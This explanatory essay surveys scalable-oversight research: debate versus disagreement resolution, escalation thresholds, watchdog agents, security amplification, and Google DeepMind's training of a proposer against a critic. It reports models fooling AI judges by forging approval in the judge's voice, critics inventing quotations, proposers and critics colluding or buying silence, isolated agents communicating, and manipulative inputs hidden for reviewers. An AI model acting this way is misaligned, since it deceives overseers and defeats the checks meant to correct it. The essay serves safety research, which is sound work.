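*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of cooperation with debate. Two AI models answered difficult multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests, and the researchers kept 620 questions on which exactly one model was right. In a debate, each model defended its first answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, each model looked for the premise or step on which the disagreement depended, then kept its answer or switched to the other one, until they agreed or had taken five turns.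 A weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, then read the exchange and gave its verdict.

| What the judge relied on | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Separate arguments from each consultant | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
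| Always following the better consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

With debate, these judges did no better than chance at choosing between the two answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Disagreement resolution did better, but mainly because the consultants usually settled the question themselves. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which they agreed. Many of those answers were wrong, a result that Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap.

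A judge who always followed the better consultant would have done slightly better still, without any discussion, but in practice the judge wouldn't know which consultant was better. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each consultant was right about half the time. In that version, disagreement resolution averaged about 59% accuracy and beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, so it did more than favor the better consultant.

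The benefit depended on how strong the judge was. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges by how well they did without help. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 percentage points more accurate than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a stronger judge can learn something from the conflict. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single pair of fairly old models, but it fits the hospital case. A pharmacist who can follow the arithmetic on a disputed line probably gains from hearing both sides, while someone who can't may do better to let the experts work it out.

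Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest, and they acknowledge that both methods are vulnerable to dishonest ones. A malicious proposer could use disagreement resolution to talk the critic out of a valid objection. The hospital could let the two sides confer but keep the critic's first objection on file. The pharmacist could then check a random sample of the cases in which the critic withdrew an objection.

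### When to escalate

A dispute between two agents can trigger escalation, and so can a single judge's doubt, which researchers have tested more thoroughly. Jain and colleagues ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence. They sent the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less to human raters. On those sentences, the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time and the AI verdict 60.5%, although the AI was more accurate overall. Using the human verdicts there raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, and giving the raters search results and evidence raised it to 91.3%. They chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

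The second judge can also be a stronger model. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, used a cheap model called JEV to decide which of two answers was better, and sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. They fixed the threshold for uncertainty in advance and tested it on 1,610 pairs of answers. JEV sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. On two new sets of questions that were hard for JEV, it sent 74% to GPT-6. Accuracy exactly matched that of GPT-6 alone, but the saving fell to a quarter.

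JEV's confidence was less useful when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, or when JEV had to judge prose without a reference text. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which other cheap judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Second opinions from those judges would have exposed few of these errors, which is another reason to keep checking some cases at random.

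With about 100 labelled examples, picking the threshold that looked best carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. Picking one that still looked safe under a cautious estimate cut the risk to about 5%, and setting a separate threshold for each type of work cut it to under 1%. The hospital should therefore set separate thresholds for dose calculations and screen layouts.

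The potential harm matters as much as the doubt. Suppose a ten-minute hearing lowers the chance of a wrong verdict from 5% to 1%. The hearing is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does more damage than losing 250 minutes of the pharmacist's time. Her attention is also limited. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a reviewer who tired after 25 cases let through 57% of dangerous actions when she was sent every action, but 42% when she was sent only 64% of them.

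### Who pays for the hearing

Under the earlier fixed payoffs, Bob stayed silent unless he was more likely than not to win. Wagers let him act on a weaker suspicion. Suppose he thinks he has a 20% chance of proving the dose calculator faulty, and Alice thinks she has a 95% chance of defending it. Bob can risk about 13 points to win 53, and Alice can risk about 63 to win 3. Whoever loses, the pharmacist keeps the 10-point difference, which is enough for a ten-minute hearing.

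If Alice puts her own chance at only 80%, their odds agree and nobody pays for a hearing. But the pharmacist still has to decide how much risk to accept, because she now knows there is a one-in-five chance of a dangerous fault. She shouldn't install the code on those odds, so she should either reject it or investigate at her own expense.

### How deep to go

Most of the benefit may come from the first objection. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings, judges that also heard a critic were 7 to 16 points better at separating right answers from wrong ones than judges that heard only the proposer's defence. Leaving out the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

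In the other two pairings, the critic didn't help. It was about as good as the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. A designer could therefore start with one independent critique, after testing that the critic is better than the judge at the task and that the judge checks the critic's objections.

Some disputes need at least one more layer. Suppose Bob correctly reports that the calculator divides micrograms by 100, but a later line divides the result by 10. The dose is then right, and a hearing that ended with Bob's objection would reject sound code. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) show in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* that paying only for the first layer encourages sellers to leave out facts like the later line. In their example, one true fact raises the estimated probability of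 an event from 10% to 40%, and a second lowers it to 20%. A seller who knows both earns more by revealing only the first.

Their remedy is to let others sell information about the information, down to a fixed depth. The buyer must still have what it learned at each level when it makes the final decision. In their example, a buyer learns that raw legumes are toxic and then, one level down, that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer no longer has the second fact when choosing a meal, it settles for less healthy rice. Similarly, the pharmacist needs to know about the second division when she returns from the disputed line to the whole program.

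### When the arbiter is still unsure

The disputes that reach the pharmacist will be harder than average. *The Judging Game*, an article in the Journal of Legal Studies, describes the same effect in courts. Cases with a clear outcome tend to settle before they reach a judge, so even a competent judge's decisions on the rest can look like coin tosses. To find out how good an arbiter is, the hospital would have to include some disputes whose answers it already knows.

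The overseer's confidence is worth recording along with her verdict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, and their highly confident verdicts were more reliable.

An unsure arbiter can ask for more argument, but a test may settle the matter sooner. The pharmacist could enter the order for the 3-kilogram newborn and see whether the program displays 0.015 or 0.15 milligrams. If no test is available, she has to weigh the harm of installing faulty code against the harm of rejecting sound code. If the first is 100 times worse, she should accept a change only when she is more than 99% sure the code is sound.

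The overseer also has to settle the bets. If she returns both stakes whenever she is unsure, the side that expects to lose gains by confusing her. If she always rules against the proposer when unsure, a critic can defeat sound code by confusing her. Paying each side in proportion to her final confidence in it weakens both incentives, but the losing side still gains if it can lower her confidence that it is wrong from 90% to 60%.

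## Guarding the arbiter against manipulation and collusion

A debater who expects to lose can gain by confusing the pharmacist, which is one of the milder ways to manipulate an arbiter. A malicious argument leads her to a wrong verdict by means other than good reasons, such as a threat, a forged record or a true story that frightens her. Adding copies of her does not by itself protect her, because an argument that works on her will probably work on every copy.

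Voting among copies of one overseer protects against random failures, but it doesn't help against an attack that fools most of the copies. Christiano illustrated this with copies of himself. He wrote that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of ten copies can cope with that, since two of them are very unlikely to feel the urge at once. But if a clever argument can persuade him to sabotage the group's work, which is the kind of input he called an attack, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten.

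Christiano expected people, and models trained to imitate them, to have many such weak points, because complicated systems usually have many security holes.

### Charlie and Denise

In the post that introduced Alice and Bob, Christiano gave the arbiter two guards he called watchdogs. Charlie, a third AI agent, sees each of Alice's and Bob's statements first and may object that it is malicious. If Denise, a fourth agent, defends the statement, she and Charlie argue about it in front of Hugh. If the objection stands, whoever made the statement automatically loses the original dispute.

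| What happens | Charlie's payoff | Denise's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie does not object | 0 | 0 |
| Charlie objects and Denise does not defend | 1 | 0 |
| Charlie objects, Denise defends and Charlie wins | 1 | −1 |
| Charlie objects, Denise defends and Denise wins | −1 | 1 |

At the hospital, Alice might defend the division by 100 by falsely claiming that the drug's manufacturer has certified it. Charlie objects, Denise stays silent because she would lose, and Alice loses the dispute about the calculator.

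Charlie and Denise could also manipulate Hugh, so they need watchdogs, who need watchdogs in turn. Each pair has to be safer than the one before, meaning less able to come up with a malicious statement. Later pairs might be less intelligent or send shorter messages, or people might handle their answers more carefully. The chain ends with agents so simple that Hugh can recognise their malicious statements without help.

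Christiano admitted that this leads to a "slightly problematic proliferation of agents". Five pairs of watchdogs would bring the total to twelve agents. Most of them would have little to do if objections were rare. But if every argument took ten statements and every statement led to a dispute, the fifth pair would have to argue 100,000 disputes.

The regret argument used for Alice and Bob also limits the watchdogs' mistakes. Let R again be the most points either watchdog can fall behind a strategy that always judges statements correctly. Let m be the number of malicious statements that escape, c the number of those that Denise successfully defends, and w the number of harmless statements that the watchdogs wrongly condemn.

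- Charlie falls behind by at least m + c − w. He misses one point for each malicious statement he ignores, falls two points behind for each one he challenges in vain, and gains an undeserved point for each wrongful conviction.
- Denise falls behind by at least w − c. She misses a point for each wrongful conviction and gains an undeserved point for each malicious statement she defends.

Neither figure can exceed R. Adding them gives m ≤ 2R, and since c is at most m, w is at most 3R. With R = 20, at most 40 malicious statements escape and at most 60 harmless ones lead to a conviction, however many statements the agents make, provided R doesn't grow. These limits count every statement equally, but a single statement that persuaded the pharmacist to switch off the watchdogs could do far more harm than forty lies about screen layouts.

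### Can someone always show that a statement is malicious?

The count assumes, as Christiano acknowledged, that for every malicious statement some argument would convince Hugh it is malicious, and that Charlie does nearly as well as a strategy that always finds that argument.

This is plausible for the invented certificate, since Charlie can ask to see it. A true statement is harder to challenge. Suppose Alice mentions that a newborn died at another hospital while the staff waited for a software update. The story is accurate and has some bearing on the harm delay can cause, so Charlie has to show that it affects the pharmacist more than it should. He can say how rare such deaths are, but she has to weigh his reply after the story has frightened her. She usually can't rule on whether a statement is manipulative without hearing it.

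An agent like Charlie that is too weak to invent a manipulative argument may also be too weak to recognise one from Alice. Recognising manipulation is probably easier than inventing it, but Charlie must also prove it to someone else, and the model critics of Saunders and colleagues sometimes failed at that step.

Christiano suggested two ways to weaken the assumption. The first is to allow for borderline statements, so that the watchdogs need to expose only clearly malicious statements and defend only clearly innocent ones. The second is to let Charlie inspect the reasoning behind a statement for signs of malicious intent. This helps only if there was malicious intent and Charlie can understand the reasoning.

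A simpler safeguard is to ban some kinds of statement. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to misjudge. The hospital could exclude stories about individual patients and admit only statistics. This would keep out some honest evidence, but the pharmacist wouldn't have to judge anyone's motives.

### Measuring security by the attacker's effort

In October 2016 Christiano proposed making the arbiter herself harder to attack. He used the term "security amplification" for the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. He measured an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent behave badly. If finding such an input would take more time than any attacker has, it may exist without ever doing damage.

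Developers would distil the group of copies into a new model between rounds, and each round should multiply the difficulty of fooling the overseer. Suppose an attacker needs a million attempts to find an input that fools one copy. After six rounds, the attacker would need a trillion attempts if each round made this ten times harder, but only seven million if each round added another million.

Christiano set out several limits of this process. It can't fix an agent that often fails on ordinary inputs, so the first copies must already be fairly secure. It removes weaknesses that came from the human but not those that learning introduces. It also can't protect an overseer from the model she is training, since distillation already requires her to judge that model well.

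### Meta-execution

Christiano proposed meta-execution, a method in which no copy sees the whole input or follows the whole chain of reasoning. The copies work with messages that contain text and pointers to other messages. A copy can open a pointer, pass it on unopened, create another copy, ask a copy a question or send a reply. The first copy receives a budget of, say, a billion operations and gives part of it to each copy it consults.

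The hospital could check the dose calculator in this way:

1. One copy receives the question "Is [code] safe for [orders]?", where the brackets are pointers. It opens neither and asks a second copy whether [code] converts every unit in [orders] correctly.
2. The second copy obtains a list of pointers to the branches and sends each branch to a different copy.
3. The copy responsible for the microgram branch asks another copy what the branch does to the number, and learns that it divides by 100.
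4. A further copy sees only the question "Does dividing micrograms by 100 give milligrams?" and answers no.

Suppose Alice has hidden a persuasive note to reviewers in the code. Only the copy that opens that line reads the note, and its task is to report whether the line is an instruction or a comment. The other copies learn only that it is a comment. Each copy's input therefore depends partly on the attacker and partly on other copies, which try to write messages that copies like them can handle safely. The attacker has to find an input that still does harm after those copies have processed it.

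### The magic phrase

Christiano tested the idea on three imagined weaknesses. In the simplest, a copy fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". The group has to remove this weakness without discovering the phrase, because a smarter attacker may know phrases that the group hasn't found.

When a message contains the phrase, meta-execution gives each word to a different copy, which can answer questions about it. Other copies then piece together the meaning, for example that someone is not doing a certain activity and that the activity is a card game. No copy reads the three words in order, so the attacker has to get a copy to write the phrase. Copies can make that difficult by varying their wording at random. If a copy chooses each of the three words from ten equally good alternatives, it will write the phrase in about one message in a thousand.

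Over a thousand such messages, however, the chance that it appears at least once is 63%. Christiano answered that voting can deal with the remaining failures, as long as the attacker can't make the phrase likely. He didn't try to protect a copy that fails on words as common as "one more", since such a copy would have been too insecure to start with. Breaking every message into words would be slow, so he would spread the work over several rounds. One round might split long messages into sentences, and another sentences into words.

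### The unreasonably compelling argument

Splitting up the text does not protect against an argument that is wrong but very persuasive, because someone eventually has to evaluate it. Copies can at least evaluate the argument in outline. For example, one copy might be asked whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and ask questions about each part without reading the original wording.

Christiano proposed a test for arguments that persuade more than they should. If you knew you would evaluate an argument correctly and believe its conclusion, you could accept the conclusion straight away. An evaluation has therefore gone wrong if you see exactly how the argument persuaded you and don't think it should have. Copies can apply this test to a record of their own reasoning. If they approve the record of a bad argument, either a step contains a trick, which further splitting may expose, or the record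 as a whole has misled them.

A record that misleads its reviewers could defeat the method. An argument might persuade one copy, the record of that evaluation might persuade the next, and so on at every level, which Christiano called a fixed point. However many rounds of review were added, attacking the group would be no harder than finding such an argument. But he struggled to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure it would count as manipulation, since the copies would be accepting the argument for reasons they endorsed.

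A shared false belief is a fairly ordinary example. Suppose the pharmacist wrongly thinks that a drug comes in vials of 10 milligrams per millilitre. Every copy of her will accept a calculation that uses this figure, including those that review the record. An attacker who knew about her mistake could exploit it. Adding another level of review would not expose the error, but reading the label would.

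Splitting an argument can also hide errors that someone reading all of it would notice. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater might define the same term differently in different parts of an argument, and that human judges who see only the smallest pieces might miss this. For example, one copy could approve a claim in which "dose" means the dose per kilogram, while another approves a claim in which it means the total dose. Both claims could be correct, but a conclusion that combines them would be wrong by a factor of three for the 3-kilogram newborn. Cross-examination, in which one debater questions the other about earlier claims, avoids this problem.

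### The broken intuition

Some judgments have no obvious parts. Christiano imagined questions that a person can answer in twenty seconds without being able to explain the answer. Most answers may be right, but a few may be badly wrong. For example, a thought experiment about torture in a simulated world might upset someone so much that they answer irrationally.

As precautions, he suggested that the copies could ask the question in many random variations, look for general reasons to distrust intuition on that subject, and compare the answer with answers to similar questions. They could also treat the answer as one piece of evidence among others.

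At the hospital, copies might have to judge whether clinicians will notice a warning on the screen. A red border may make the warning look prominent to the copies, even though busy clinicians ignore it. Changing the words won't reveal the mistake, and if every variation produces the same wrong answer, none of the precautions will work. Christiano replied that it isn't clear why anyone could call the intuition faulty in such a case. That is a reasonable answer for questions about values, but whether clinicians notice a warning is a matter of fact, which the hospital can check by watching them use the screen.

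### How small the pieces must be

Christiano presented all this as informal reasoning. He had experimented with meta-execution in a programming project, which made him more hopeful. He suggested tests in which people would play the copies and evaluate arguments in outline, to see whether they did as well as when they read the arguments directly. In a note he later added to the proposal, he said the basic approach still seemed plausible but meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own.

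In a follow-up post, he tried to define when a piece is small enough to be safe. He imagined a person making up questions at random, using many different methods. If a question Q comes up with probability µ(Q), its complexity is −log µ(Q), so rarer questions count as more complex. The group is safe if it can break every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack on one copy.

Half of the time, the imagined person makes up a larger question and picks one of the N subquestions it leads to. A subquestion such as "When did this happen?" is more probable because many larger questions can lead to it. If m equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion, it is at least m/2N times as probable as any one of them. With N = 16, a subquestion that comes from 64 such questions is at least twice as probable as each of them, which makes it at least one bit simpler. If it comes from fewer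 than 32, this calculation doesn't guarantee that it is simpler. To get the guarantee, a subquestion therefore has to leave out a good deal of information about the question it came from.

Christiano felt fairly safe in assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful person who knew the risks, but not that 10³⁰ would contain none. He thought people could test the smaller number. Ten people who each made up a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and he guessed that looking deliberately for attacks would make the search 10 to 1,000 times as efficient. But a copy limited to 100 million possible messages can receive only the equivalent of two words at a time, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000.

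### Wei Dai's questions

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, pointed out that people have abilities they can't break into parts. A translator who has learned French from thousands of examples may be able to use that knowledge only by reading whole sentences. Christiano accepted that the group would lose such abilities. After enough rounds, it might not know French and could only recommend a dictionary. He hoped it could still become arbitrarily intelligent by learning to use outside sources, including human experts.

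Dai's more serious worry was that people's understanding of how to be helpful works in the same way. The system depends on copies that try to help the user and leave her in control, which Christiano called being corrigible. If they see only fragments, they may take requests too literally and misjudge what she wants. Consulting outside experts brings back the original problem, because long conversations could corrupt the experts and short ones would leave out too much. Dai saw no clear way for a system to safely learn how to be helpful.

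The dose calculator shows how much a fragment can leave out. A pharmacist who sees 0.15 milligrams next to a newborn's weight may notice at once that something is wrong, but a copy that sees only the number has no reason to object.

Christiano replied by distinguishing mistakes from deliberate resistance to correction. Dai had described an AI that, when asked to make money, hacks into a bank without realising that its user would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a capable agent would probably avoid. He wanted instead to rule out an agent that hides the hack because it expects the user to correct it. A system that makes mistakes but accepts correction can still improve.

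He also acknowledged that well-behaved copies can form a badly behaved group. One copy might ask what the pharmacist wants and learn that she wants fewer alarms. Another might ask what would best achieve this and be told to switch the alarms off. Neither copy asks whether she would approve of that. Christiano recommended asking what the system should do given its best guess about her values, because the answer could then be to check with her.

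Discussion of security amplification later faded. One reader found only one passing mention of it or meta-execution in three years of posts on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and asked why. Another answered that the approach sounded like building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

### Attacks that nobody intends

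Christiano mainly hoped to protect an overseer during training by making her smarter than the agent and letting her read its reasoning. She would then see any attack the agent planned and could prepare for it. Dai objected that training can produce an attack the agent never planned. An agent may think about something unrelated in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. The agent then gets a high reward, and training makes that way of thinking more common. The overseer can't catch this by looking for bad intent in the agent's reasoning, because the agent has none.

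This can happen quickly. Suppose one answer in a million contains a phrase that makes the judge give the maximum reward of 1, while other answers earn 0.7 on average. If each round of training scales the frequency of each answer in proportion to its reward, the odds that an answer contains the phrase grow about 1.43 times per round. After 39 rounds, about half of all answers contain it.

Another researcher replied that training usually changes a model gradually, so developers could keep earlier versions and find out when the problem began. With 1,000 saved versions, about ten tests would find the starting point if each test halved the range of versions left to check. Dai doubted that keeping old versions would be enough. Even an unintelligent search finds every flaw given enough computing power, and future training methods may improve a model in sudden jumps. The overseer also has to recognise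 the flaw each time she tests a version.

Developers could limit the search by keeping the trained model's behaviour close to the original's. Christiano considered this but thought the overseer would still need to be secure, because a competitive system has to search many possible actions for the one rated highest. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will exploit its flaws unless developers add a safeguard. They propose training a critic alongside the proposer, but their critics learned to exploit the AI judge too.

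### Buying the critic's silence

Critics and watchdogs are useful only if they really oppose the agents they check. Alice and Bob can't both gain in a dispute, but they can if Bob never starts one. His silence about the faulty dose calculator raises Alice's score from −1 to 1 and lowers his by only one point. If she could transfer 1.5 points to him in return, both would score higher than if he had objected, and the hospital would install the faulty code.

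Christiano's agents are episodic, meaning that each cares only about its payoff in the current episode. A promise of future favours is therefore worth nothing to them, and the game gives Alice no way to reward Bob immediately. Wagers weaken this protection because attention points carry over from one dispute to the next. Alice could transfer points to Bob by making a bet she knew she would lose, so designers who use wagers should watch for bets that make no sense. Isolation can also fail in practice. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that AI agents OpenAI had meant to isolate had communicated with one another.

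Changing the payoffs can remove the shared gain. If both agents scored 0 for an undisputed proposal, the total would always be zero, and Bob's payoffs would stay the same. But Alice would score more by proposing sound code that looked faulty, because she would earn a point whenever Bob wrongly disputed it. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Bob comments on every solution and the two agents always divide one point, so they cannot both gain from a deal. This requires the judge to read every exchange, which is practical for an AI judge but not for a pharmacist.

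### Agents with a goal outside the game

Payoffs don't restrain agents that want something other than points. If Alice and Bob both want the hospital to use the faulty code, Bob may give up his point. Copies of one model are especially likely to share a goal, and they may be able to coordinate without communicating, because each can guess what the other would do. If Charlie and Denise are also copies of that model, they may keep quiet about the fault too.

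Buhl and colleagues plan to use a model that simulates human judges, and they worry that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Developers could test whether the judge model is capable of this, but Buhl and colleagues don't know whether such tests could still offer reassurance about a very capable judge.

Kenton and colleagues on Google DeepMind's debate team write that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win, and that models that are already somewhat misaligned "could easily collude in the debate to fool the judge". They want to start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude, and to train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". Roughly, this means that a small step towards cooperation reduces a debater's reward. If one debater, Bob, goes from ignoring 1% of his opponent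 Alice's errors to ignoring 2%, he wins less often, and training pushes him back towards 1%. But if he always ignores a certain kind of error, training can't reward him for pointing it out, because he never does.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a weak form of collusion. They told Alice and Bob to cooperate against a deliberately weakened judge, with Alice giving wrong answers and Bob leading the judge to the wrong verdict. During training, Alice stopped following her instruction and solved the problems properly, and her best accuracy roughly matched that in debates without the instructions. Bob kept inventing errors, and the judge believed him often enough to perform worse. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a goal that a model has already learned may be much harder to remove than an instruction.

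For models in use that may be misaligned, the team recommends training them for debate first and then sometimes running full debates to catch bad behaviour. The hospital could also use critics from a different company, and compare the errors Bob reports with those he misses. If he finds nearly all the planted flaws but the pharmacist keeps finding others in changes by Alice that he let pass, he may be protecting her, though her flaws may also be harder to see than the planted ones.

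## Training a model against its critics

Stopping a faulty proposal does not improve the next one, so developers can also train the proposer on the outcome of each dispute to write proposals that survive criticism. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that received higher rewards more common. If an AI judge sets the reward, the model may learn to fool the judge instead of doing the task, which is a form of reward hacking.

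### How criticism becomes a training signal

Kenton and colleagues train one model to play both Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic. The two split one point according to the votes of a weaker, fixed judge.

After training, the developers use only Alice's first answer. Bob and the judge are there during training to make the reward accurate, and users never see their work. At the hospital, the AI coding system would have trained on many thousands of disputes over practice problems before it rewrote the dose calculator, and the pharmacist would receive only the code.

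For this reason, Kenton and colleagues don't require Bob to be honest. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues his side as strongly as he can, whatever the facts, and they would accept lies from him as long as Alice learns to answer correctly. This seems reasonable only if the judge can usually tell real flaws from invented ones.

The scheme uses an AI judge because people are too slow. One attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Many qualities, such as whether code will be easy to maintain, also have no automatic test. People write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

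Kenton and colleagues mainly want to prevent bad habits that start with a mistaken reward. Suppose a coding agent finds that it can pass its tests by changing them, and the judge doesn't notice. Training then reinforces changing the tests, and if this happens often enough, the agent may learn that any means of reaching a goal is acceptable. A critic that points out the altered tests would prevent the reward.

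### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues published a test of the method in August 2026. Alice and Bob were a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress and to do one comparison run. They trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half.

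The judge could solve 67% of the test problems by itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Both players could think privately before writing, and the judge had to rule on Alice's final answer, regardless of how it rated her reasoning.

For each problem, the training program picked Alice's or Bob's turn at random and generated several versions of that turn. When it picked Bob's, it compared several critiques of the same solution from Alice. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and averaging the votes made the reward less noisy. If a judge has a 70% chance of accepting a solution, averaging eight votes reduces the standard deviation of the reward from 0.46 to 0.16.

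| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads only her solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Her answer is compared with the true one | 1 | 77.3% |

The run with true answers shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. Without a critic, Alice's accuracy peaked 4.67 percentage points below that level, and adding Bob recovered 2.11 of those points:

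(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The 45% figure is rough. The share recovered would be 23% if the true accuracy of the runs with a critic were 73.7%, the low end of their 95% interval. It would be 66% if the accuracy of the single run with true answers were 75.9%, the low end of its interval. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

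### Why a stable judge matters more than two points

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. The researchers could see the peak because they had the answers, but on tasks without known answers, nobody would know when to stop training, and the finished model might be much worse than it had been halfway through. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

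Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It falls when the judge accepts more wrong answers and also when it rejects more right ones. In this invented example, Alice gives 1,000 answers each time, of which 700 are right:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | Extra reward for being right | Coefficient |
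|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Alice fools the judge | 690 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Bob fools the judge | 70 of 700 | 6 of 300 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The fifth column shows how much Alice gains by solving a problem correctly. At the start, a right answer earns 0.90 on average and a wrong one 0.30. Once she can fool the judge, a wrong answer earns 0.80, so she has much less incentive to improve her mathematics. This fits Kenton and colleagues' unconfirmed suggestion that the peak was higher because a more reliable judge let Alice keep learning mathematics for longer before she came to rely on persuasion.

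The transcripts show how Alice fooled the judge when she had no critic. She began to write comments that approved her own work in the voice of the judge or a nonexistent Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile over the course of a day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed. Alice answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain. She wrote into her solution a passage in which Bob could find no flaws and the judge praised the logic. The real judge accepted the solution.

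She had assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. A critic could have pointed out in one sentence that the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or that it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over all the combinations of remaining letters gives 704.

When Bob took part, Alice stopped impersonating others, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. Early in training Bob often conceded, but later he rarely did. Some of his objections were sound. In one case, he showed that Alice's minimum depended on a value that the numbers in the problem could never reach. Others were quibbles about wording, and these seldom won a majority of the votes. Bob learned the same behaviour whether he was told to be honest or to argue as strongly as he could.

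Three simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions and chose the better one, she learned to fool it even faster. Asking her for short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Debates with a critic that didn't learn did about as well as having no critic, or worse.

Training with a critic is slower, partly because only half of the examples train Alice's solutions. The researchers also had to cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

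### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, Alice fooled it quickly. Adding Bob as a critic slowed this down, and letting Alice reply to his critique slowed it further. With the reply, Alice's accuracy came close to her accuracy with the stronger judge and no reply. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, adding a reply showed no benefit.

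The arguments were poor. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and claimed she had misread the problem. She answered in bold type and capital letters and accused him of misrepresenting her. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with her reply than without it.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference, but their models had not been trained to debate. The critics mostly erred by letting wrong answers pass. Rebuttals are probably more useful once training has taught the critic to bluff, because they can then correct its false claims.

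### Instructions to give wrong answers

The collusion test described earlier was one of several runs in which the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. In the others, Bob had his usual instructions or took no part. At first Alice obeyed, but she sometimes revealed the instruction. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". In these runs too, she learned to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy came close to what she reached without it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that giving a correct answer was an easier way for her to win than hiding a mistake.

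This happened with and without a critic, so the reward alone was enough to override the instruction. As before, the standard judge's verdicts stayed more reliable when Bob took part as critic. With the weakened judge and no critic, Alice learned to ignore the instruction over about the first 20% of training and then began to fool the judge.

### When the critic fools the judge

The researchers got these results only after limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every dispute, because the judge tended to believe longer critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. This may be because she had little to learn from. As the last row of the invented example shows, a right answer earns hardly more than a wrong one when the judge rejects nearly everything.

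Bob also has the advantage of going second. He can tailor his attack to Alice's solution, while her solution has to withstand any attack he might choose. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models, critics will learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict them.

To fix this, they told Bob the limit and subtracted points in proportion to how far he exceeded it. His private thinking remained unlimited. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the disputes, but Alice's accuracy remained stable.

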